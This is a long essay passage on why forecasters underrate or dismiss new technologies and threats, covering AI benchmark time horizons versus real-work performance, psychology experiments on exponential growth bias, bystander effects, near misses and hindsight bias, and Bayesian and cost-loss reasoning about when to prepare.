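In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark tests are misleading. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. After adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that its models succeed four times in five on tasks that take about 16 minutes. For Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

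Part of this gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but a specialist who already knows the program might need only a tenth of that. Dividing the benchmark horizons by ten would still leave them three or four times too long for everyday research work. The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of task. METR needs tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on things only colleagues know.

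If the gap stayed at thirty-three times, or about five doublings, it would only cause a delay. At one doubling every four months, AI would do at work in 2028 what it does on tests today. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the task lengths OpenAI recorded rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. That evidence covers a short period at one company. Researchers may also give better models harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold the success rate down even as the models become more useful.

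METR has been trying to make its tests more like real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

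These results suggest why forecasters can underrate AI and still be right to doubt the boldest promises. Companies can train a model by trial and error on any task that a computer can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and these tasks also make convenient forecasting questions. The most alarming forecasts also depend on AI doing work that is much harder to mark, such as choosing what to research or deciding whether a test is worth running.

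Some of the most consequential predictions cannot be judged yet. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so the lack of a large effect on employment so far does not refute him.

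## Experiments on why people underrate growth and danger

When a panel of forecasters guesses too low, the score measures the size of the error but doesn't identify its cause. The forecasters may have misread a growth curve, been influenced by one another, or made a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong. Psychologists look for causes by giving people the same facts, changing one feature of the task and seeing whether the answers change. They have studied four ways people might underrate a growing technology or a danger. They have also studied a fifth effect, hindsight bias, which influences people who judge the forecast afterwards.

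### Guessing where a curve will go

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years, and asked them to guess its value in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor daily experience of growing quantities improved the guesses.

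Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases, then 200 three days later and 400 three days after that. Someone who extends the latest rise in a straight line will expect 200 more cases every three days, and their forecast will fall further below the true count as the outbreak keeps doubling.

| Day | Straight-line guess | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | 400 |
| 9 | 600 | 800 |
| 12 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
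| 21 | 1,400 | 12,800 |

The guess is a quarter too low on day 9, which could be mistaken for bad luck, but by day 21 the true figure is nine times the guess.

The participants in 1975 may have predicted no better than a straight line would. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that the participants' answers fit a simple model in which people multiplied by a constant factor at each step, but as if the growth rate were typically less than a fifth of the real one. Someone who perceived exactly a fifth of the real growth rate would predict that the pollution index rises by 22 per cent a year instead of 172 and reaches about 400 in 1979. A straight line through the last two values reaches 613. As the paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series did not help.

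Presenting growth as a falling series did help people estimate it. A growing population, for example, can be shown as a rising number of people per square kilometre or as a shrinking area of land per person. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found much smaller errors with falling series, and about a quarter of the people who saw these written as numbers continued them correctly.

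A reasonable objection to the original task is that the answer of 22,000 is right only if the growth continues, which participants could not tell from five numbers. A participant who expected the government to act before pollution had risen 7,000-fold had good reason to guess low. The experiment therefore does not distinguish failing to multiply from expecting a slowdown.

In one study from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) avoided this problem by asking about the past. In late March 2020 they paid Americans online to guess how many coronavirus cases the country had recorded on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives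 understated it more than liberals did, so the guesses probably reflected the news people followed as well as their arithmetic. Some participants may also have half remembered a recent total and spread it over the week.

Lammers and his colleagues then tried two corrections. In one study, half the participants first read a short message explaining that many people wrongly imagine cases growing linearly, when American cases were doubling every three days. Compared with the other half, their guesses curved upwards more and they supported social distancing more strongly. But the message made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to see, so some participants may have given the answers they thought were wanted.

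The other study has less of this weakness, because everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time. Participants had to predict the total 15 days ahead, after five doublings, when it would be 32 times the starting number. Half of them guessed at once, and the others first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Lammers and colleagues found that the step-by-step group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher. This group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in 40). The study measured opinions on one day and did not check whether anybody stayed at home.

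The scale of a graph also affects how well people predict growth. On a *logarithmic* scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. During the pandemic, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people on 20 graphs each. They still badly underestimated exponential growth on ordinary graphs, most of all when the epidemic was well advanced, but some of their predictions from logarithmic graphs were nearly correct. This fits with *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), in which 521 people extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias.

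People can also underrate the benefit of slowing an epidemic, even by their own estimates of its growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which people estimated an epidemic's size under fast growth and under slow growth, and how many cases the slower growth would avoid. The third answer should equal the difference between the first two, but 66 per cent of those who saw growth rates and 76 per cent of those who saw doubling times gave a smaller number.

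### Smoke in a waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and a few minutes later began pumping white smoke through a wall vent. The smoke thickened until it filled the room, according to CNM's psychology textbook. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. Others sat with two accomplices of the experimenters, who looked up briefly and went back to their forms, according to Macmillan's textbook. Of these students, 10 per cent reported the smoke. When three genuine participants sat together, somebody reported it in 38 per cent of the groups.

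That last figure is well below the 98 per cent of groups expected to report the smoke if each person had acted as people did alone. The chance that all three would stay seated would then have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 per cent. The samples were tiny, though, with ten students in the version with accomplices and eight groups of three.

The students who kept writing later told the experimenters that they had taken the smoke for steam or a fault in the air conditioning, and all of them said they had dismissed the idea of a fire. Seeing other people stay calm apparently changed what they thought the smoke was, so they did not knowingly ignore a danger.

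In a companion experiment, participants could not see one another's faces. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed they were the only listener, and others believed that one or four other people were listening too. Everyone who believed they were alone went to help, 85 per cent of them before the seizure ended. Among those who thought four others could hear it, 31 per cent helped before it ended. These students knew it was an emergency, so the more likely reason for their delay is that they expected somebody else to act. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter from a network that promotes research replication, calls this "diffusion of responsibility".

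Having more listeners might not have left the victim any worse off. If five people hear a seizure and each has a 31 per cent chance of helping promptly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener. That assumes they decide independently, as people in separate rooms do. The students in the smoke-filled room could watch one another, so one person's inaction gave the others a reason not to act.

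Later evidence from real disputes is more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and reported in 2019 that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined more than 100 experimental results and found that the presence of others discouraged helping less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. A fight is easy to recognise, while an outbreak in its first weeks is more like smoke that might be steam. The original study is therefore still relevant to ambiguous threats, but it doesn't prove that crowds ignore emergencies.

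### Escaping by luck

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses the term *near miss* for an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People might learn caution from such an escape or conclude that they were never in much danger.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges managers this way will promote people for having been lucky and miss the chance to fix whatever nearly went wrong.

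In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave every participant figures on how likely the equipment was to fail, and gave only some of them an extra paragraph about earlier lucky escapes. Those who read the extra paragraph chose the riskier option more often. The same probability of failure worried them less, though they did not necessarily think that failure had become less likely.

Escaping harm can be a good reason to lower an estimate of risk when nobody knows the true risk. Suppose a family moves to the coast and thinks it equally likely that hurricanes flood their street half the time or one time in ten. They start with a 30 per cent chance of a flood in any given hurricane. If the first hurricane leaves the street dry, the lower rate becomes more likely and their estimate should fall to about 24 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would be a mistake, as would lowering it at all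 if reliable records had already established the odds. The participants in the experiment had failure figures in front of them, so a sensible change of estimate probably cannot explain much of their boldness.

Near misses can make people more cautious as well as more complacent. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. People might take more risks after a storm changes course, for example, but more precautions after a tree lands a metre from the bedroom. The pattern appeared in studies of hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and oil rigs, and among people with different amounts of experience of such hazards. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, but the near-miss studies included a sample of NASA staff, which is an advantage over experiments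 that used only students.

### Optimism about oneself

In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chance of owning a home 44 per cent higher than their classmates' and their chance of having a drinking problem 58 per cent lower. At least some of them were wrong, because the members of a group cannot all have a lower risk than the group's average. Psychologists found the same pattern with many other groups and hazards, and it became one of the best-known results in their field.

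Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that accurate answers can make a group look too optimistic. Suppose a disease will strike 5 of 100 students. Ten students have a family history that gives them a 41 per cent risk, and the other 90 have a 1 per cent risk, so the average risk is 5 per cent. Many studies ask people to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3. The 90 low-risk students correctly mark −2, say, and the ten high-risk students mark +3, the highest answer available. The average answer is −1.5, which looks like optimism even though every student answered correctly.

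The artefact is strongest for rare misfortunes, which researchers ask about most often. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies designed to avoid the artefact and found no sign of wishful thinking. Other experiments are also evidence against a simple wish for good news as the explanation. People tend to think they are less likely than average to have rare good luck and more likely than average to suffer common misfortunes, apparently because they think hard about their own chances and hardly at all about anybody else's.

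Defenders of Weinstein's finding reply that the statistical problem is smaller than critics suggest, and that researchers can avoid comparisons with an average by checking people's predictions against what later happens to them. The reply is fair, but the size of the original effect remains uncertain. The finding is also the hardest of the five to apply to famous dismissals, because Stoll and Krugman were judging what the internet would do to shops and economies, not their own chances of falling ill. Optimism about oneself might help explain why a householder on a flood plain goes without insurance, but that is complacency rather than dismissal.

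### How hindsight distorts the judge

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments on hindsight with students in Israel. The students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the passage. The others also read a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as the true one, and three times out of four that ending was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

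Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2 per cent. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed that it had. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons in six versions of the experiment, covering four events, and the announced ending seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending that students believed also affected which facts seemed important to them. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed important to those who believed that the British had won, and much less so to those who believed that they had lost.

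In a second experiment he told 80 students the ending but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This removed hardly any of the effect, which was still 9.2 points. When another group guessed how students who had not been told the ending had replied, the effect was 8.7 points. A modern reader of Stoll's article, or of the minutes of a planning meeting in 2016, faces a similar task.

Hindsight bias cannot explain why anyone dismissed the internet or a pandemic, since people like Stoll did not know how things would turn out, but it makes his error look worse than it was. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, so an event that deserved a 20 per cent chance beforehand would seem to have deserved about 33 per cent. The effect was stronger for less likely outcomes, the kind that fill lists of bad predictions. It may be stronger still for famous events,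 because the students learned the outcome from a single added sentence, while people hear how famous events ended for decades.

Hindsight can also lead to complacency indirectly, because someone who believes that past surprises were easy to foresee will expect to notice the next one in time. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened, and they remembered almost none of those events as having seemed unlikely.

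Replications have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as medium-sized. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, has nearly the same title as the Brazilian paper and reports its result in almost the same sentence, so the two may well describe the same data, which would leave one success and one failure.

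The wider literature offers more support for hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviews studies that found it in medical diagnosis, patent disputes and court cases, among other settings. He reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they once thought might work. Some of the change in people's judgments after they learn an outcome is legitimate learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* examines earlier work in which people who showed hindsight bias also became better at estimating new items of the same type.

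### Which effects appear in real cases

Exponential growth bias has the best evidence outside the laboratory, because Lammers and his colleagues asked people about a real epidemic while it was happening. The same error appeared in the summer of 2022, when mpox spread to countries where it had been rare. In 1,275 forecasts about the outbreak by 442 people, individuals tended to guess too low.

It is harder to show the bias in a particular official or expert. People still show it when they have mathematical training or are paid for correct answers, but experts seldom have to rely on intuition, and their low forecasts of solar power and Covid cases could have had other causes. Lammers and his colleagues say that President Trump displayed the bias when he stressed how few Americans were infected. He may have, but he also had other reasons to sound reassuring, including an upcoming election.

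The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is a well-documented case of people misreading near misses. Pieces of insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance matter because the shuttle had always come home after them. Then a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and seven astronauts died. Britain's experience of SARS looks similar, since all its patients survived and its health department then planned for only a small outbreak. To prove that this lucky escape made British officials complacent, we would need a record of them treating it as evidence of safety, and their use of SARS as the only model comes close to that.

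The social effects are plausible, but nobody has demonstrated them in a famous dismissal. In early 2020 journalists and officials could see one another advising the public to worry about flu, much as the students in the waiting room could see one another writing. But they also had the same case counts, so they might have given the same advice independently. Nobody took charge of the 12 actions that followed Exercise Alice, which resembles diffusion of responsibility, but bad management alone can also leave a job unassigned. Putting a name beside each action would fix the problem in either case.

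The experiments don't explain several of the older cases. Rutherford had no growth curve to misread, and the *New York Times* writer who mocked Goddard was wrong about physics.

### Bias or a reasonable bet

Many dismissals may need no psychological explanation. When evidence is thin, careful people will judge some things unlikely, and some of them will happen. Fischhoff wrote that where information is limited, "occasional surprises—and resulting failures—are inevitable", and that it is unfair to blame the decision-makers without improving the system they work in.

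In 2021 a forecasting site asked whether the WHO would declare a new international health emergency by the end of July 2022. The WHO declared one for mpox a week before the deadline. *Monkeypox* (Burton, 2022) reports that the crowd's estimate never went above 46 per cent and ended at nearly 30. That final estimate was reasonable, even though the outbreak was already under way. The WHO had declared six such emergencies in the 14 years since its current rules took effect, which implies about a 35 per cent chance in any 12 months, and its advisers had considered mpox in June 2022 and recommended against a declaration. The forecasts of the outbreak's size are stronger evidence of bias, because many people made them and their errors tended to be in the same direction.

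A complete set of forecasts with probabilities could help separate the two explanations by showing whether the doubters were well calibrated. More examples of people being wrong would not, since we would expect some errors under either explanation. If the doubters gave each of 100 things a 10 per cent chance of mattering and 30 mattered, thin evidence would not be a good excuse, at least if the cases were independent. Stoll and Rutherford did not state probabilities, so no one can apply this test to them.

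An experiment can test more directly whether people err from bias or from thin evidence, by holding the evidence fixed and changing how it is presented. A person making a reasonable bet on thin evidence should not change it because a graph has a logarithmic axis, or because someone asks for four intermediate estimates before the final one. Lammers's participants did change their answers, although they all had the same case count and doubling time, which is strong evidence of bias. If they had changed their answers only after receiving new facts, thin evidence would have been the better explanation.

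By this standard, bias explains low guesses well when something is already doubling at a known rate, as the coronavirus was in March 2020. Guessing from thin evidence explains most of the older dismissals of technology at least as well as bias does. Wise found that predictions of no change failed about as often as predictions of change. If people generally underrated new things, predictions of no change would have failed more often.

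The low forecasts about AI could belong in either group. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament partly to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, so it did not test how forecasters read growth. The institute's panel later forecast METR's time horizon, and the median expert's figure of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours. The experts may have extended the curve by eye and failed to multiply, or they may have multiplied correctly and expected progress to slow down. We can't tell which from a single number. To help distinguish these explanations, the institute could use the step-by-step method, giving every panellist the recent doubling time and asking half of them for estimates at two-month intervals before the final one. If that half gave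 much higher final forecasts than the others, the panel had been misjudging the curve. If both halves gave the same answer, the experts were probably expecting a slowdown, and the remaining question would be whether they had good reasons to expect one.

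## How much past dismissals prove, and when to prepare anyway

People who cite Stoll's article in an argument about a new technology usually want readers to conclude that the technology will matter because experts dismiss it, as they dismissed the internet. That doesn't follow, because experts also dismiss things that come to nothing. A weaker claim is worth testing, either that a technology is somewhat more likely to matter when experts dismiss it, or that their dismissal should at least reassure nobody.

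### How far a dismissal should move the odds

*Bayes' rule*, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. To find the chance that a dismissed technology will prove transformative, take the share of all technologies that experts dismissed and that proved transformative, and divide it by the share that experts dismissed. In symbols, with T for "the technology proves transformative", D for "experts dismissed it" and a bar for "given that":

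P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

The rule is easier to follow with counts. In this invented example, companies promote 100 technologies, and 10 of them prove transformative.

| | Transformative | Not transformative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Experts did not dismiss it | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Experts dismissed the 68 technologies in the top row, and 8 of those mattered. If all we know about a technology is that experts dismissed it, its chance of mattering is 8 in 68, or about 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before we knew that. These experts missed four-fifths of the technologies that changed the world, and their mistakes could fill a list of famous blunders, but their dismissal of a technology raises its chance of mattering by less than two percentage points.

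If the experts had dismissed only 5 of the 10, the chance would be 5 in 65, or about 8 per cent, and their dismissal would be a mild reason for doubt.

The result depends on how often experts dismiss things that matter compared with things that don't. In the table those rates are 80 and 67 per cent, a ratio of 1.2, so a dismissal multiplies the odds that a technology matters by 1.2. To raise a 10 per cent chance to 50 per cent, the ratio would have to be 9. Experts would have to dismiss, for example, nine of the ten transformative technologies but only nine of the other ninety. No one has found experts who are wrong that consistently.

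The starting figure matters much more. With the same ratio of 1.2, a dismissed technology has a 34 per cent chance of proving transformative if 30 in 100 promoted technologies do, and about a 1 per cent chance if only one in 100 does. It is therefore often more useful to argue about which reference class to use than about the experts' record.

Nobody has the real counts. To get them, researchers would have to list the technologies being promoted at some date, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and record which ones experts dismissed. Decades later, judges who had not seen those opinions would decide which technologies had proved transformative. The scored collections of old forecasts come closest, but they start from predictions rather than a full list of technologies, so they don't record what experts thought of each one.

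The researchers would also need a rule for what counts as a dismissal by experts. If one sceptical professor is enough, experts have dismissed practically everything, and a dismissal carries no information. Requiring most specialists in a field to agree would make the counts more useful, but the internet might then not qualify as dismissed, since Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman all thought they were arguing against the majority.

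Some dismissals carry no information because they are made out of habit. An essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, describes a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be right just as often. Alexander adds that employers may come to prefer such people. In another of his stories, a queen lives beside a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and she promotes the advisers who always say it is safe over those who sometimes raise false alarms. An adviser who always said it was safe, without ever looking at the volcano, would have a 97 per cent chance of finishing a 30-year career without a mistake. If ten such advisers agree, the queen may feel much safer, but she has learned nothing, because they all used the same rule of thumb.

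These are parables, so they can't show how often real experts behave this way, but they do suggest asking a sceptic for reasons. Newcomb was wrong about flying machines, but an engineer could check his arguments about weight, wing area and landing. A reader could learn more from those arguments than from the fact that an astronomer was doubtful.

### The threshold for preparing

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to prepare. Suppose that a threat would cause a loss L, that preparing costs C, and that preparation would prevent a share e of the loss. If the threat has a probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Preparing costs C for certain, plus an average of p(1 − e)L for the damage it cannot prevent. Preparing is the cheaper choice when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

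p > C/(eL)

With C = 1, L = 100 and e = 0.2, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If being unprepared for a transformative technology would cause a loss of this size, 12 and 8 per cent are both high enough to justify preparing. With C = 10, the threshold is 50 per cent, and neither is high enough. The table gives the average total cost of each choice.

| Probability | Do nothing | Prepare at a cost of 1 | Prepare at a cost of 10 |
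|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 | 10.6 | 19.6 |
| 8% | 8 | 7.4 | 16.4 |

In this example, changing the experts' record moved the probability by four percentage points, while changing the cost of preparation moved the threshold by 45. So it can be more useful to find out what preparation would cost than to determine how reliable the experts are.

A dismissal can be accurate and still complacent. A minister who says that a threat with an 8 per cent chance of arriving will probably not arrive is correct. But if he therefore refuses to spend 1 on preparing, he is complacent whether or not the threat arrives. If preparing costs 10, refusing is sensible, even if the threat does arrive.

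People who agree on a probability can behave differently. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Alexander describes surveying a forum on probabilistic reasoning where many regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in case someone could one day revive them. The regulars put the chance of success at 12 per cent, slightly below the 15 per cent estimated by a control group with no interest in the procedure. Alexander concedes that both figures may be much too high.

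He sees the same difference in reactions to the coronavirus. On 6 February 2020 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that it "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", then published an article urging people to buy food and supplies. Her forecast was wrong, but she was not complacent. The forecaster Liptay applied the distinction to governments, telling UnHerd that their failure was in not acting, rather than in missing what was coming: "they should have taken action on it anyway".

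### What weather forecasters worked out

The threshold comes from the *cost-loss model* used in weather forecasting. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) traces the idea to two papers from 1919 and 1922, in which Ångström compared the cost of protection with the value at risk. In the basic version, which Richardson sets out in *Predictability and economic value*, protection prevents the whole loss. If a council can grit a road for C and so avoid losing L, it should do so whenever the chance of ice exceeds C/L. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) divides the cost by only the part of the loss that protection can prevent, which is eL in the formula above.

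The few ratios that researchers have estimated from real decisions are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft with fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower should therefore protect the crop when the chance of rain is 4 per cent, even though a forecaster who said "no rain" on such days would be right 24 times in 25.

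Yes-or-no forecasts serve such people badly. Richardson examined five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. Yes-or-no forecasts gave users with a ratio of about 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users below 0.2 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. "This will not become a pandemic" is also a yes-or-no forecast, and Alexander wants journalists who relay such statements to ask the experts how confident they are.

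American law has a similar test for negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose and damaged other boats, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. By this test, an owner can be careless even if the barge never breaks loose and there is no damage to sue over.

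### Starting while the threat is still small

The cost-loss rule leaves out the time that preparation takes. If a threat doubles every d days and preparing takes t days, the threat will double t/d times before preparations are finished. If it doubles every three days, about as fast as American coronavirus cases did in March 2020, and preparing takes 30 days, it will double ten times and grow by a factor of 1,024. Hospitals that will be overwhelmed at 100,000 cases therefore have to start preparing at about 100.

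A small number of current cases is not in itself a reason to delay preparing. Alexander remembers people saying in 2020 that there was no need to panic because the United States had only ten cases, and he compares this to staying calm because an asteroid heading for Earth is several weeks away. The comparison is a little unfair, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while many outbreaks of ten cases die out. That possibility is a good reason to lower the estimate of p.

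The starting point also depends heavily on the growth rate, which is uncertain early on. If cases double every four days instead of three, they double seven and a half times in 30 days, and preparation can start at about 1/180 of the critical level. Shortening the preparation makes an even bigger difference. If a health service has already designed its tests and signed its contracts, it may need only 15 more days. Even with cases doubling every three days, it can then wait until the threat reaches 1/32 of the critical level. In the hospital example, it could start at about 3,100 cases instead of 100, when it would be much clearer whether the outbreak was growing. Designing tests and signing contracts is cheap, so it can be worth doing even when the threat is far too unlikely to justify closing schools.

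### The cost of false alarms

A planner who prepares for a threat that has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of happening will usually find that it doesn't happen. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) treats Aesop's fable as a cost-loss problem. Responding to an alarm costs the villagers $60, for six people losing an hour's work at $10 each, and the likely loss to a wolf is $600, for three sheep. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false. By this arithmetic, the villagers were wrong to stop coming after two or three false alarms.

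But a warning only helps people who act on it, so Roulston and Smith add a response rate that falls as false alarms become more common. Their simplest version assumes that every forecast probability is equally common and that the response rate equals the warning threshold, so 30 per cent of people respond if the threshold is 30 per cent. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution then rises from nearly zero to 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

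That result depends on an assumed response rate and changes under other assumptions. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, a higher threshold could cut average costs by more than half if confident forecasts were common and people only mildly disliked false alarms. It saved less than 5 per cent when events were rare and the public was very impatient. Keeping quiet about rare disasters to preserve trust may therefore gain very little.

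Tornado warnings are a good test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the country's south-east. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were frequent were more likely to act.

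But those people were describing their own behaviour, and research on casualties suggests the opposite. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, so there probably is some cry-wolf effect, although areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. A false alarm that closed schools for a month would probably reduce trust more than one that sent people to the basement for half an hour.

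Regulators may raise fewer false alarms than their critics suppose. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that people had described as needless regulation. They judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 swine flu campaign and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was unsettled.

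Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their study cannot establish that. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and strong evidence later showed that the danger was not real. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which did great harm by frightening parents although regulators never acted on it. They also had no complete count of precautionary measures or of missed dangers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their 88 cases.

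The simplest reply to the objection is to include lost trust in C, the cost of preparing. If that raises C from 1 to 2 in the earlier example, the threshold becomes 10 per cent, so a 12 per cent chance still justifies preparing but an 8 per cent chance no longer does.

Stating a probability with each warning should also limit the damage. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that Ebola might spread out of control, quoting an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. She also urged people early on to prepare for the coronavirus. Alexander does not count the Ebola warning as a failed prediction, because she said only that the epidemic might become a disaster. That is fair to Tufekci, but anybody who warns about everything could use the same excuse. If someone gives a probability with each warning, others can check, after enough warnings,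 whether that person's warnings deserve attention.

### Tiny probabilities and ruinous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. With C = 1, e = 0.2 and a loss of a trillion, it is five in a trillion, and few people could be confident that any threat is less likely than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him many times over. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

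The most useful reply is that we need evidence for e as much as for p. When a threat is purely speculative, nobody may know whether a precaution would reduce the danger or increase it. If the two effects are equally likely and equally large, e is zero on average, and no loss, however large, makes the precaution worth taking. Forecasters also can't check estimates of tiny probabilities, because they would need billions of comparable cases to show that one in a billion was better calibrated than one in a million. A planner can reasonably insist on a base rate or a known mechanism before using such a number. Neither reply solves the philosophical puzzle, but the puzzle is no reason to ignore a pandemic or any other threat with a chance of several per cent.

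The rule can also lead people to prepare too little. Lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* include a warning that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below the threshold even though the catastrophe would ruin whoever took the risk. Suppose a family's house is worth £300,000, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and costs £400 to insure. The threshold is 0.13 per cent, slightly above the risk, so under the rule the family should go without insurance. Most families would be wise to buy it anyway, because losing their home would be far more than 750 times as bad as losing £400. Richardson acknowledges that the model assumes a user who cares only about long-run average expense. That assumption fits a council gritting roads every winter much better than a country facing a single severe pandemic.

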